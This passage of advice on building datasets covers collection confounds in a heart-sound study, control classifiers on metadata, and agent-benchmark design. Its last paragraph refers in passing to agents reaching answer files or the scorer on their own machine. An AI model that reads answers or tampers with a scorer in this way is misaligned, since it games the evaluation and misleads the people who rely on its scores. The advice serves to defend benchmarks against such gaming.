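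A team planning a dataset should focus first on collection, because it is the only stage that is expensive to redo. In the heart-sound study, recruiting patients with every diagnosis at all three hospitals might delay the start by months, but if the diagnosis can be inferred from the hospital, the team may have to record the dataset again.

A team that inherits a dataset should first find out how the files were made, then split them by person or source and run control classifiers on whatever metadata remain. If a control predicts the label, the team can look for a subset in which the classes were handled the same way, but it has to test that subset too, as CMMD's D1 group showed.

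Developers of agent benchmarks should first move the answers and the scorer off the agent's machine, since one exposed file can make every other precaution useless. A private test with regular new questions is worth its running costs mainly when many teams compete on the benchmark and have a reason to train on it.
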